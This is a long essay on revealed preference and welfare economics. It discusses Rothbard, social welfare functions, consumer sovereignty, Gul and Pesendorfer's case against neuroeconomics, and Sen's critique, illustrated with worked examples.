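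Observability therefore supports a rule about evidence, such as trusting purchases over questionnaires when people have a motive to lie, but not a definition of welfare. A doctor can measure a patient's weight much more accurately than his pain, but that doesn't make weight a measure of pain. And if feelings really can't be observed, nobody can check whether choices are a good guide to them. Baujard describes the risk that, when analysts measure something other than well-being, a policy may raise the measure while people's lives get worse. Choice may still be the least bad evidence available. *Hedonism and welfare economics* (2010) comes close to this view in arguing that economists do better to measure welfare by preference satisfaction than by happiness.

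### Every exchange a gain

Rothbard drew much more radical conclusions from choice. His principle of "demonstrated preference" is that only a person's actual choice shows what she preferred at that moment. A man who spends an hour at a concert instead of the cinema preferred the concert. Unlike Samuelson, Rothbard refused to assume that a person's ranking stays the same from one purchase to the next, so on his view the tests that Afriat and Varian later devised would not show whether anyone is rational. He also attacked Little as a behaviourist. Little wanted to do without preferences, whereas Rothbard thought that purpose distinguishes human action from the movement of stones.

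Rothbard argued that two people who trade voluntarily both prefer the trade to no trade, so both benefit. An envious neighbour may complain that the trade hurts him, but Rothbard thought economists should ignore him, because he could be joking or lying and has demonstrated nothing by his actions. Every voluntary exchange is therefore a gain for society by Pareto's criterion. Governments, however, depend on taxes, and they would not need to force people to pay if people would pay as much voluntarily. Rothbard inferred that every tax harms someone and concluded that no act of government can ever increase "social utility". He presented this argument as science, free of ethical judgement.

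If Omar buys a used car from Nora and the brakes fail the next day, the exchange still shows only that both expected to benefit. Rothbard conceded in a parenthesis that this is, strictly, all any exchange shows, but he dropped the qualification in the next sentence. If he had kept it, his theorem would have been about people's expectations, not about how their lives go.

Rothbard's treatment of third parties is weaker still. If someone buys the house next door to Nora and opens a nightclub, she has taken no part in the sale, so by Rothbard's rule an economist doesn't know whether she lost anything. That is different from knowing that she lost nothing. He at first respected this difference when he turned to governments. If officials forbid a trade, he wrote, the traders lose and the officials gain, so economists can say nothing about the total. But a few lines later he concluded that such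 interference can never increase social utility, which doesn't follow. It is also unclear how he could know that the traders lost. The trade never took place, so by his own principle they never demonstrated a preference for it.

The American economist William Baumol argued that people might want to be taxed. Everyone in a valley may want a dam, yet each may hold back his share in the hope that the others will pay. All of them could then prefer a rule that makes everybody pay. Rothbard replied that people who really wanted this would pay without being forced, but a person can refuse to be the only one who pays and still want everyone to pay. His better reply was that Pareto's criterion requires unanimity, so a single person who objects to the tax defeats Baumol's argument. But the same standard also defeats the claim that every exchange is a gain, since an exchange may keep a neighbour awake.

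The theory still has supporters. Fegley and Israel (2024) call it a scientific breakthrough and defend it against Wysocki and Dominiak, who argued a year earlier that both of its main conclusions are false.

### Whose values?

Most economists who favour choice make a more modest claim to neutrality. An analyst who overrules Omar because she cares more about safety than he does replaces his values with her own, whereas she seems to leave her values out if she counts only what he would pay. Samuelson compared this to studying Robinson Crusoe, since an economist can work out how Crusoe should organise his island to suit his odd tastes without sharing them.

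But Crusoe lived alone, and an analyst with ten car buyers has to add up their gains and losses. Suppose that making cameras compulsory would lead to mass production and cut the price to $50. Nora and the two buyers like her would save $25 each, or $75 in all. The other seven would pay $50 for something they value at $40, losing $70 in all. The net gain is $5, so the rule now passes. But if the seven are poorer and the analyst thinks a dollar matters twice as much to them, she will count their loss as $140 and reject the rule, even though the buyers' choices are the same.

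Economists write the general problem as a social welfare function, an idea they owe to Abram Bergson and Samuelson:

*W* = *w*(*U*₁, *U*₂, …, *U*ₙ), with ∂*w*/∂*U*ᵢ > 0 for every person *i*

Here *U*₁ is the first person's utility, *U*₂ the second's, and so on. The condition means that social welfare *W* rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody else's changes. Choices can help to determine each *U*, but they cannot determine *w*, which sets how one person's gain weighs against another's loss. How to weigh them is an ethical question, and a cost-benefit analyst who simply adds up dollars answers it by counting every dollar equally. The analyst thereby takes a position on the distribution of income, which the welfare economists of the 1930s officially left to politicians, according to Mongin's *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?*

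The economist Mark Blaug thought that value judgements come in even earlier, before anyone adds up different people's welfare. He argued that calling an outcome Pareto optimal already assumes, among other things, that each person is the best judge of her own welfare. Pieter Hennipman replied in 1992 that the theory was, or could be, purely factual. Hands finds that the two were often addressing different questions. If "better off" means only "in a position she prefers", it is a factual question whether anyone can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But an economist who recommends an outcome for this reason is making a value judgement that preferences matter. If she also ignores health, regret and everything people say about their lives, she is making a further value judgement that these don't matter.

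Defenders of choice can accept this and argue that deference is the value judgement most people can share. Bergson held that an economist should take her welfare principles from the prevailing values of the community she studies. Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" is similar. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters may defer to Omar because people usually know what they enjoy. Another may defer out of respect for his autonomy. Someone who believes that some things are good for everyone may still accept that reasonable people weigh them differently. All three can agree to leave Omar's decisions to him while disagreeing about what welfare is.

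I would not call a rule with that much support arbitrary, and it is easier to defend to the public than an official's list of what makes a good life. But the rule people are likely to agree on is weaker than the one in the camera calculation. Sunstein proposes only a presumption in favor of choices that mainly affect the chooser and are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. Evidence that a choice will make someone's life go badly can defeat that presumption. Shared values are a good reason to give choices a large part in judging policies, but if they justify that, other shared values should count as well. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, argue that leading economists of the twentieth century, whatever their theories, gave weight to equality, justice and freedom when they turned to practical problems.

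### Who knows best?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that ordinary people know far more about their own situation than anyone else can. Officials, he said, must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for a particular person. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek likewise based his case for liberty on how little each person knows of what others know. Bernheim, whom Sunstein places in this tradition, adds that people know how they feel, while others "can only make educated guesses".

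The argument that people know best what is good for them gives a reason to expect choices to track welfare, which observability does not. Nora picks the cake because she knows what she likes. But the argument doesn't help anyone who defines welfare by choice, as Gul and Pesendorfer do, because it assumes that what is good for people is a fact separate from what they choose, and people can be wrong about that fact.

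How far to trust a person's choice depends on what he has to know to make it. Omar is the authority on whether he prefers chocolate to vanilla. To decide whether to buy the camera, he has to estimate how likely he is to reverse into something and predict how useful he would find the screen. An engineer with accident records may know more about the risk, and people who already own a camera may know more about how useful the screen is. Sunstein stresses that the buyer has to know how he *will* feel, not just how he feels now.

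Suppose the seven reluctant buyers, after a year with a compulsory $75 camera, would each pay $120 rather than lose it. By that figure, each gains $45 from the rule, or $315 in total, whereas the earlier figure gave a total loss of $245. The drivers may have learned what a camera is worth, or they may just have got used to having one. An analyst has to decide which figure to trust on some other basis than willingness to pay, since both figures come from it.

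The argument from knowledge can hold even if people make many mistakes, because an official who wants to overrule Omar has to choose better than he does, and she may have interests of her own. The argument fails where a mistake is common and outsiders can identify it. Bernheim and others have therefore tried to keep choice as the standard while excluding some choices.

### A right to choose badly

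The economist Abba Lerner, a socialist who loved free markets, never forgot a teacher who told him "You do not want that" after he said he did. In a 1972 passage that Econlib (2019) reprints, he explained that he would have minded less if she had refused him the thing or called him wicked for wanting it. He was hurt by "the denial of my personality". He felt the same anger when people dismissed consumers' preferences as the work of advertisers.

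Lerner was defending consumer sovereignty, a term usually traced to William Harold Hutt, a London-trained economist who taught in Cape Town. In a 1936 book, Hutt called consumers sovereign as long as they had not, as citizens, given political institutions the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* traces the concept to Mill's idea that each individual is sovereign over himself, and to a comparison between markets and elections. The American economist Frank Fetter had written in 1905 that in a market every penny gives a right to vote. The comparison is flawed because the rich have more pennies. Hutt was aware of this, but he thought there were so many poor buyers that producers would serve them too.

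Hutt defended consumers' sovereignty, as Desmarais-Tremblay shows, on grounds of liberty and tolerance, including tolerance of "tastes of which we are unable to approve". He did not claim that people choose well. He knew that others shape our tastes, doubted the value of persuasive advertising and deplored the popular taste of his day. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, likewise finds that Hutt cared mainly about who holds power in a free society and paid little attention to maximising consumers' welfare. Rothbard thought even this defence wrongly assigned sovereignty to consumers. In the Mises Institute's *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*, he preferred to speak of "individual self-sovereignty", because producers are also free to follow their own tastes and earn less.

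This argument holds however often people choose badly. If Omar has a right to decide for himself, a compulsory camera wrongs him even if it would do him good. But someone who thinks his refusal is a serious mistake can fully accept that right, and it gives her no reason to record the camera as a $35 loss to his welfare. The right also has little bearing on many of the decisions for which governments use cost-benefit analysis. A council choosing between a park and a library for the same plot doesn't overrule anyone's decision about their own life. It still needs to know which would benefit residents more, and their right to run their own lives doesn't show that willingness to pay is the way to find out.

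## Gul and Pesendorfer's defence of mindless economics

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer define welfare as what people choose, although none of the usual arguments for deferring to people's choices shows that the two are the same. They circulated *The Case for Mindless Economics* in November 2005, when some economists had begun to put people in brain scanners, and published it in 2008 in a book that also contained replies from several opponents. They thought the new research rested on a misreading of what economists claim about minds and welfare.

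### What the neuroeconomists proposed

Neuroeconomics uses data about the brain and body to study economic decisions. The data come from brain scans, patients with brain damage, and cheaper measures such as eye movements, sweating and pupil size. In *Neuroeconomics*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2004) expected such data to let researchers measure thoughts and feelings directly. They distinguished an incremental approach, which would add precision to existing economic models, from a radical one, which would rethink those models starting from the brain.

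In the slides for a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Gul and Pesendorfer attribute two claims to this movement. One is that evidence from psychology and physiology refutes standard economic models. The other is that economists cannot base judgements of welfare on behaviour, because what people do differs from what makes them happy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had argued for a return to something like Bentham's utility, the pleasure and pain people experience from moment to moment. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi had studied addicts whose plans are inconsistent over time, and concluded that a benevolent planner would want to intervene even if the addicts harmed nobody else.

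In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer calls this a caricature. He says neuroeconomists suggest exploring new measures of welfare but don't insist on them, and that many behavioural economists, perhaps most, doubt they need to know much about the brain.

### Fear, and the shape of a curve

Suppose Nora turns down a coin toss that would win her $110 or lose her $100. An economist who calls her risk averse means that her utility function for money is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Here it is concave enough that losing $100 would lower her utility more than winning $110 would raise it. Camerer and colleagues wrote that fear drives much risk-averse behaviour, and they traced the fear largely to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer ask which of the two statements is more true. They answer that it depends on the discipline,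 since economists and neuroscientists use "risk aversion" for different things.

Gul and Pesendorfer argue that an economic model is a claim about what people choose and assumes nothing about the brain. Very different brains could produce the same choices. If a scan showed little activity in Nora's amygdala while she refused the bet, the economist's curve would fit her refusal just as well.

Suppose somebody uses brain data to propose a new theory of choice. If the theory predicts choices that the old one doesn't, economists can test it by observing choices. If it predicts the same choices, Gul and Pesendorfer call the change "vacuous". In either case, they argue, the evidence that inspired the theory stops mattering once economists have worked out its predictions. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a blog post that quotes this passage, points out that Gul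 and Pesendorfer do allow economists to take ideas from psychology and to learn from experiments in which people choose in unexpected ways. They reject the use of a brain scan to overturn a model.

A reviewer on Econlib (2006) accepts the core of this argument, since a new study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to isolating economics from other fields by definition. Camerer makes the same complaint more sharply, arguing that if economics is by definition about choice data alone, there is nothing left to debate.

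But the argument is more than a definition, as Bernheim (2008) shows with two examples in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*. Some experiments suggest that people always pick the option that produces the most activity in certain parts of the brain. This finding doesn't show that people maximize utility, although it may seem to. It is consistent with any choices, including ones that violate WARP, because the activity that cake produces could rise or fall with the rest of the menu. Conversely, Nora's choices could satisfy WARP even if no part of her brain registered a value for each dessert. A checklist of things to avoid could produce such choices, just as her grandmother's rule did for coffee and buns.

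The other example is a 2004 brain-scanning study by Samuel McClure and colleagues, which found that choices involving immediate rewards engaged different brain regions, to different degrees, from choices involving only delayed ones. Some readers took this as confirmation that people give special weight to the present and so abandon their own plans. Bernheim replies with an analogy from programming. A program could handle immediate and delayed rewards in separate subroutines and still make consistent plans, or handle both with the same code and make inconsistent ones.

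### When the right choices are missing

Gul and Pesendorfer are right that economists could in principle observe choices to test any theory that makes new predictions, but often the relevant choices have not been made or recorded. A company launching a new product, for example, has no purchases of it to study. Camerer suggests that brain data might help there. He adds that economists have about a dozen theories of why people avoid bets with unknown odds, all of which fit the basic experiments. If only some of these theories are plausible as accounts of the brain, researchers could start with those.

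Camerer also answers one of Gul and Pesendorfer's criticisms directly. They wrote that he and his colleagues gave no example of a brain scan revealing a parameter that describes a person's choices, such as how much she dislikes risk. Camerer cites a 2005 study by Ming Hsu and colleagues, who used volunteers' bets to estimate a parameter for how strongly people dislike unknown odds. Volunteers with a weaker dislike showed less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Extended to zero activity, this trend predicted that patients with damage to the region would bet as if their parameter were 0.85. The estimate from the patients' own bets was 0.82.

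One close match is weak evidence that scans can usually predict choices, but it does show that they can sometimes predict the choices of people whom nobody has yet observed choosing. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the researchers still had to check the prediction against bets, and that the scan only suggested whom to test. Camerer would agree with much of that, but his point is that in decades of research on unknown odds, nobody had thought to test these patients until a scan identified the region.

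Bernheim is less impressed by successful predictions. He imagines a graduate student who predicts which shoppers will buy milk by watching who reaches out and takes a carton. Brain activity during a decision is part of the decision, so predicting a purchase from it is a little like predicting one from the shopper's reach. Economists usually want to know instead how purchases respond to prices, taxes or incomes.

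He sees more promise in traits that people have before they decide. Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k). Their employees may save more because of the plan, or because people who like saving look for employers who offer one. If neuroscientists discovered a marker of patience in the brain or the genes, economists could measure the plan's effect by comparing equally patient employees with and without one. The marker is hypothetical and would raise obvious privacy problems. But it would be neither a new theory nor a vacuous addition to an old one, so Gul and Pesendorfer's dilemma does not cover it.

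Noahpinion gives a case from finance. Over long periods, returns on shares are slightly predictable. Investors' willingness to bear risk may vary over time, or their expectations may be irrational. In the standard equation,

*p* = E[*m* *x*]

the price *p* is the expected value of the payoff *x*, weighted by a term *m* that depends on investors' preferences. A price can fall because *m* changed or because investors expect a lower *x*, and prices alone cannot show which. A survey of investors' expectations might. If the answers also predict later prices, someone could make money from them, and the survey would have improved a forecast of what people do in markets.

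Some economic theories are about how people think. Bernheim describes an experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford in which people played sixteen guessing games, each trying to hit a target that depended on the other player's guess. One theory holds that players reason a fixed number of steps ahead. The computer hid the limits and targets until a player looked them up, and it recorded the order of the lookups. Someone who reasons two steps ahead would naturally look up her opponent's target before her own, while someone who reasons one step ahead does not need her opponent's at all. When the researchers considered these records along with the guesses, they reclassified a sizable group of players.

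Burkhard Schipper argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that even standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal, so economists already make meaningful use of other evidence. In *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, Harrison and Ross defend part of neuroeconomics by arguing that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process information as unimportant to economics, but not others. Ran Spiegler, who also contributed to the 2008 book, is closer to Gul and Pesendorfer's position. Camerer credits him with the point that economists will always need to work out exactly what a model implies for choices, because this reveals predictions its inventors had not noticed.

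Despite these replies, Gul and Pesendorfer are still right that a brain scan by itself cannot refute a claim that is only about choices. But a theory covers many more menus than anyone will ever observe, and evidence about how people decide can make it more or less reasonable to trust its predictions about the rest. Bernheim also cautions neuroscientists that, until they understand the whole mechanism, they have no guarantee that patterns in the brain will carry over to new situations any better than patterns in behaviour.

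### Temptation as a choice between menus

Economists can use Gul and Pesendorfer's method to study people with inner conflicts. Gul and Pesendorfer's best-known model is about temptation, which they treat as a pattern in the menus that people choose for themselves. They credit this approach to the American economist David Kreps.

In 1979, Kreps studied the wish to keep one's options open. Suppose that at noon Nora has to book one of three restaurants for the evening. The first serves only burgers, the second only salad, and the third both. She doesn't know whether she will be hungry, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A burger is worth 4 to her if she is hungry and 0 if she isn't, while salad is worth 2 either way. The burger restaurant and the salad restaurant are each worth 2 on average, but the one with both is worth 3, because she can have the burger if she is hungry and the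 salad if she isn't.

If she knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much as its best dish. Kreps found two conditions on her choices between menus that allow for this uncertainty. The first is that adding dishes never makes a menu worse. The second is that if adding certain dishes to a short menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer menu that contains the short one brings none either. He proved that somebody who satisfies both conditions behaves as if she were allowing for a list of possible future moods. An economist can test the conditions without knowing anything about the moods.

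A person who fears temptation breaks the first condition, since for her an extra dish can make a menu worse. In 2001 Gul and Pesendorfer proposed that such a person values a menu *A* at

*U*(*A*) = max[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

where *x* and *y* both range over the dishes on the menu. The function *u* gives the value of a dish when it is the only one available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. Let *u* be 3 for salad and 1 for a burger, and *v* be 0 for salad and 1 for a burger.

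| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Value of the menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| salad | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| salad and burger | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| burger | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At the restaurant that serves both salad and burgers, Nora orders the salad, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 1. So she books the restaurant that serves only salad. This precommitment reveals a preference for one menu over another, which the model treats like any other preference. The economist doesn't have to say that burgers are bad for her or that she has two selves.

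The model does not always favour free markets either. Suppose the burger is more tempting, with a *v* of 3. At the restaurant with both dishes, Nora now orders the burger, since *u* + *v* is 4 for the burger and 3 for the salad, and the menu is worth 4 − 3 = 1. A tax that lowers the burger's *u* by 0.5 but leaves its *v* unchanged would reduce the menu's value to 0.5. Banning burgers would raise it to 3. Someone who measures welfare only by choices between menus could therefore oppose the tax and support the ban.

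But Nora chooses at noon, when she picks the menu without burgers, and again in the evening, when she eats a burger if there is one. The model counts her ranking at noon as her welfare and treats her evening choice as something she foresees. That may well be right, since people often see their interests more clearly before the food arrives, but her choices don't show which of the two should count.

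Choices may not even show that she was tempted. Imagine another Nora who believes at noon that she has an even chance of giving in to the burger, and who would feel no strain in resisting it. She values the restaurant with both dishes at the average of 3 and 1, which is 2, and she books the salad restaurant. But she is wrong about herself, and whenever somebody takes her to the restaurant with both, she happily orders the salad. She books and orders the same way as the Nora in the table, but only the Nora in the table gains by avoiding burgers. An economist could get choice evidence of her belief by offering her a bet on what she will order, but the bet would also give her a new reason to order one dish or the other. Asking her would be easier. Hausman bases a general objection to revealed preference on the fact that choices depend on beliefs.

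### A mug, five dollars and six dollars

Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from what they expected to get. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, asked what this theory implies for choices. They considered only choices made at a single time and without uncertainty, though the theory covers more.

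The utility of getting *x* after expecting *z* is

*U*(*x*, *z*) = Σ *u*ⱼ(*x*) + Σ *μ*(*u*ⱼ(*x*) − *u*ⱼ(*z*))

where each *j* is a different kind of satisfaction. The first sum is ordinary utility. The second adds a feeling of gain or loss for each kind of satisfaction separately. Nora may choose *x* from a menu if, when she expects *x*, nothing else on the menu would suit her better.

Say a mug is worth 5 to her, each dollar is worth 1, and losses count three times as much as gains. If she expects to take home the mug, keeping it is worth 5. Swapping it for $6 would be worth 6, plus 6 for the gain in money, minus 15 for the loss of the mug, for a total of −3. So she keeps the mug. If she expects the $6, swapping it for the mug would be worth 5 + 5 − 18 = −8, so she keeps the money. She could reasonably choose either. The same is true of the mug and $5. But if she expects $5 and somebody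 offers her $6 instead, she takes the $6.

In terms of choices, the mug ties with $5 and with $6, yet $6 beats $5. A transitive ranking cannot have this pattern, because two things that tie with the mug would have to tie with each other. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that the theory allows exactly those patterns of choice that could come from a ranking that is complete but need not be transitive. The theory's kinds of satisfaction, gains and losses make no further difference to what an economist would observe.

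According to Gul and Pesendorfer's slides, Kőszegi and Rabin would call this irrelevant. They regard the pang of giving up a mug as a real experience, and suspect that people give it too much weight because they forget how soon it will pass. If so, Nora may turn down good money to avoid a minute's regret. A theory that only drops transitivity allows the same choices but does not describe the regret or how long it lasts, so it cannot be used to identify her choice as a mistake.

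The theorem also covers only the looser version of the theory. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, notes that most applications use a stricter one, in which people form the best expectation that they will be able to stick to. He gives an example with three options: $1,000 for certain, an even chance of $2,900 or nothing, and a gamble that pays nothing with 50% probability, $2,000 with 25% and $4,100 with 25%. Offered only the first two, a person takes the $1,000. When the third is also available, she takes the second. She can't count on taking the $1,000, because if she expected it, she would switch to the third option at the last moment. This violates WARP. Freeman shows that the stricter theory must still satisfy three conditions that together are weaker than WARP, so choices could refute it.

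However, Freeman proves that a reference-dependent theory can fit any choices if researchers place no limits on what people's reference points may be. Blow and Vincent Crawford similarly found that, for ordinary shopping, such theories fit virtually any data unless people's sensitivity to gains and losses is constant and economists can model their reference points. This supports Gul and Pesendorfer's suspicion of theories with variables that nobody observes. It also suggests a use for the evidence they want to exclude, because if researchers find out what Nora expected, perhaps by asking her, her choices can contradict the theory.

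### Neural evidence since 2008

In 2008 Bernheim challenged neuroeconomists to produce a new economic model, originally derived from brain research, that improves the measurement of how a standard condition, such as a price, affects a standard economic choice. A 2015 Noahpinion post argued that psychology had made modest but real contributions to economics, especially in finance, but found no comparable success for neuroscience. It concluded that Gul and Pesendorfer had been right about how hard it is to derive economic models from brain research, though their logic was not watertight.

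Much later work on psychological subjects has kept to their method. In the July 2026 version of their research, Blow and Crawford still analyse reference-dependence with the tools of consumer theory. They stress that reference-dependence is not inherently irrational, since people may have a complete and transitive ranking of changes even when they have no such ranking of final outcomes. Pesendorfer's list of publications includes a January 2026 paper with Gul on risk aversion and a forthcoming paper with Gul and others, *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, on a subject as psychological as temptation.

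It is still unsettled whether brain scans will eventually meet Bernheim's challenge. Camerer wrote at the outset that the case for neuroeconomics rested mostly on promise and could not be rejected until enough time had passed to judge the promise unfulfilled, but he did not say how long that would be.

### Welfare as a definition

Gul and Pesendorfer's second argument is that economists' notion of welfare is, as their slides put it, "a definition, not a theory". No experiment can disprove a definition, so the argument does not depend on how well brain scans predict anything. Critics can only offer a different definition, and Gul and Pesendorfer think neuroeconomists have none to offer.

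By this definition, a change makes Nora better off if she would choose it. A Pareto improvement is a change that some people would choose and nobody would refuse. Gul and Pesendorfer use the idea to assess institutions, without trying to improve anyone's aims. Suppose an office canteen serves burgers and salads, and everybody who eats there would vote to drop the burgers. An economist can call the canteen inefficient, meaning that its customers would all agree to a change. She may also expect the menu to change or a rival to open across the road. She can reach these conclusions without knowing whether dropping the burgers would make anyone happier.

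They contrast this with the work of a therapist, who may try to change what a patient wants. A neuroeconomist who judges welfare by happiness, they argue, is either recommending that people change their preferences or asking someone in authority to intervene on their behalf. They call this "a form of social activism". The title of a second paper by the two, *Welfare without happiness* (2007), summarises the same position.

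Camerer says that the picture of the neuroeconomist as a therapist backed by the state is false. He points out that the American government's consumer protection agency invited behavioural economists to advise it in 2007. He also notes that societies already restrict the choices of people whom they expect to choose badly. In most American states, for example, teenagers may consent to sex several years before they may drink beer. Someone has to ask whether such rules make sense, and assuming that people's choices never go against their true preferences does not help.

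Noahpinion objects that judging welfare by choices is just as much a matter of opinion as judging it by happiness. Gul and Pesendorfer can avoid this objection as long as they use "welfare" only to report what people would agree to, as in the factual reading of Pareto optimality that Hennipman defended. But then the definition alone gives nobody a reason to drop the burgers. It also doesn't count against someone who wants governments to aim at happiness, since she can let economists keep the word and go on arguing about the aim.

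Gul and Pesendorfer have a stronger case when they say that brain science offers no replacement for choice as a standard of welfare. Bernheim agrees, though he is more hopeful than they are about what neuroeconomics could add to the study of choice. To build a measure of welfare from brain activity, researchers would have to know which activity is pleasure, make sure that they had missed no other part of well-being, and decide how to add up signals from different regions and times. Even the first is a problem. Researchers classify activity as pleasurable only because people choose the things that produce it or say that they feel good at the time, so a neural measure has whatever flaws those choices or reports have.

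Bernheim also doubts those reports. If a survey asks Nora to rate her happiness from one to seven, she has to decide what a four means, and she may take it to mean a typical day. If her life improves, her typical day improves too, and she may still answer four.

Miles Kimball and Robert Willis give another reason not to equate happiness with welfare in *Utility and Happiness*. They propose that happiness is partly a baseline mood and partly a short-lived response to news about how one's life will go. Suppose Omar wins a promotion, is elated for a month and then feels much as he did before. The promotion may still be doing him good. But on their theory, his elation is evidence of how much he wanted the promotion, even though it isn't a choice. Someone who agrees with Gul and Pesendorfer that happiness isn't welfare may therefore still have good reason to study happiness.

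If a person always chose one option over another, however the choice was presented, but a brain measure ranked the other option higher, Bernheim would trust the choice. He would suspect that the measure left out something important to the person. This is a reason to trust choices as evidence of welfare, but not to define welfare by them.

### A tourist in London

Omar, a Chicagoan visiting London, knows that the British drive on the left, but he looks the wrong way from habit and steps off the kerb in front of a taxi. Nobody forced him to, so if his choices define his welfare, he seems to be better off in front of the taxi.

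Gul and Pesendorfer discuss tourists like him in a passage that Camerer quotes. They suggest that the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming may violate "a subjective constraint on the set of feasible strategies". Omar would prefer to cross safely, but that strategy isn't available to him. He chose his best available option, so stepping out doesn't reveal a wish to be hit.

Camerer thinks that this stretches the word "constraint" too far. The word would fit a tourist in a neck brace, but Omar can turn his head. His mistake resembles the ones people make in a test that John Stroop devised in 1935, in which they have to name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. If the word "green" appears in black ink, many of them blurt out "green" and then correct themselves. An American crossing a London street also has to suppress an automatic response that is usually correct. People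 get better at such tasks with practice and worse when they are tired or distracted, so Camerer predicts that tourists talking on their phones will step into traffic more often. Gul and Pesendorfer could describe each of these effects as a constraint that loosens or tightens, but they would need the psychology to know when it does.

Their reading works well in one respect. If the council paints "look right" on the road, it gives Omar a strategy that he didn't have and would gladly use, so an economist can approve of the paint without claiming to know better than Omar what is good for him.

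But she can no longer learn what he wants just by watching him cross. A man who wanted to be hit, and was under no constraint, would take the same step. If Omar jumps back when somebody shouts, she could treat the jump as a better guide to his preferences than the step, but only if she believes he hadn't noticed the taxi when he stepped out, which is a fact about his mind.

The idea of a subjective constraint also weakens the case against the therapist. If safe crossing can be unavailable to a man who is free to turn his head, then quitting may be unavailable to a smoker who is free to throw away her cigarettes. An official who takes them from her could say that he is giving her an option she lacked, not overruling her preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer would presumably want to know whether she would have agreed to this beforehand, but if nobody ever gave her that choice, there is no behaviour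 from which to tell.

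## Sen: a choice does not explain itself

Omar stepped in front of the taxi by accident, so his step reveals little about what he wants. Amartya Sen's objection to revealed preference also covers deliberate, fully informed choices. Nora may turn down something she would enjoy because she thinks taking it would be rude or wrong. Somebody who records only what she did cannot tell her refusal from dislike. Sen developed the objection in papers published in 1973, 1977 and 1993.

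### Acting on preferences one does not have

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen asked why anybody would find the weak axiom plausible. Samuelson had wanted a theory without traces of utility. But if we drop every idea of preference, and know only that Nora took cake on Monday and fruit salad on Tuesday from the same trolley, her choices cannot contradict each other. They seem to clash because we assume that she has a ranking, that it lasted from one day to the next, and that both choices express it. In a passage that Silva-Leander quotes, Sen wrote that the rationale of the whole approach lies in "this assumption of revelation".

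The assumption can fail when people's results depend on each other's choices. Say Nora and Omar share a kitchen, and each must decide whether to clean it this week. The numbers show how well off Nora would be in each case.

| | Omar cleans | Omar doesn't clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nora cleans | 3 | 1 |
| Nora doesn't clean | 4 | 2 |

Nora and Omar each gain 1 by leaving the mess, whatever the other does. If both pursue their own advantage, they end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

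Sen observed that people can escape the dilemma if they behave "as if they are maximizing a different welfare function" from their own. If Nora and Omar both act as if they liked cleaning best, they get 3 each. Peacock points out in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on Sen, that following a moral rule makes the players better off according to their true preferences. But an economist who sees Nora clean, and knows that she expects Omar to clean too, will infer that she prefers the 3 to the 4, when she actually prefers the 4.

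People playing this game in laboratories often cooperate. Some game theorists attribute this to a lack of strategic sophistication, but Sen thought the players might be more sophisticated than the theory allows. A player might ask what preferences she would like the other person to have, and then act as if she had those preferences herself.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, started from the economist Edgeworth's claim that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth himself thought that the people of his century were mostly "impure" egoists. Sen argued that revealed preference theory makes the principle true by definition. If choosing *x* over *y* reveals a preference for *x*, and utility is just a numerical record of preference, then anyone who chooses consistently maximizes her own utility, even if she is "a raving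 altruist or a class conscious militant".

Sen also disputed that choice is our only way of finding out what someone thinks of the options. He recalled an English literature examination in Calcutta in which candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and then answer the question "Whom would you choose?"

To describe what the definitions obscure, Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. If knowing that somebody is being tortured makes you feel sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. More exactly, a person acts from commitment when she chooses something that she believes will leave her worse off than another available option. This excludes people who harm themselves by mistake, because they don't believe their choice will leave them worse off.

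Sympathy causes few problems for economists. If Omar's gloom makes Nora gloomy and she spends $20 to cheer him up, she benefits too. But commitment, in Sen's phrase, "drives a wedge" between a person's choices and her welfare. One of his examples was the 1970s boycott of South African avocados in protest against apartheid. Suppose an avocado costs $2 and Omar would get $3 worth of pleasure from it, less 50 cents for the guilt he expects to feel. Buying it would leave him 50 cents better off, but he still refuses. An analyst who goes by his choices will conclude that an avocado is worth less than $2 to him.

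Omar may get some deeper satisfaction from keeping to the boycott, worth at least another 50 cents, but the only evidence for it is the refusal it is supposed to explain. Sen's answer to the claim that Omar must get it, according to Osmani in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, is that people often do things because they feel they ought to, whatever satisfaction follows.

Sen conceded that commitment is rare in everyday shopping. He thought it mattered more for voting, for public goods such as parks and street lights, and for work, since no employer can supervise everything an employee does. He also made fun of the idea that people always answer questions in the way that benefits them most. In his example, a stranger asks a local man the way to the railway station. The man points at the post office and asks him to post a letter on the way, and the stranger agrees, planning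 to open the letter in case it contains anything valuable.

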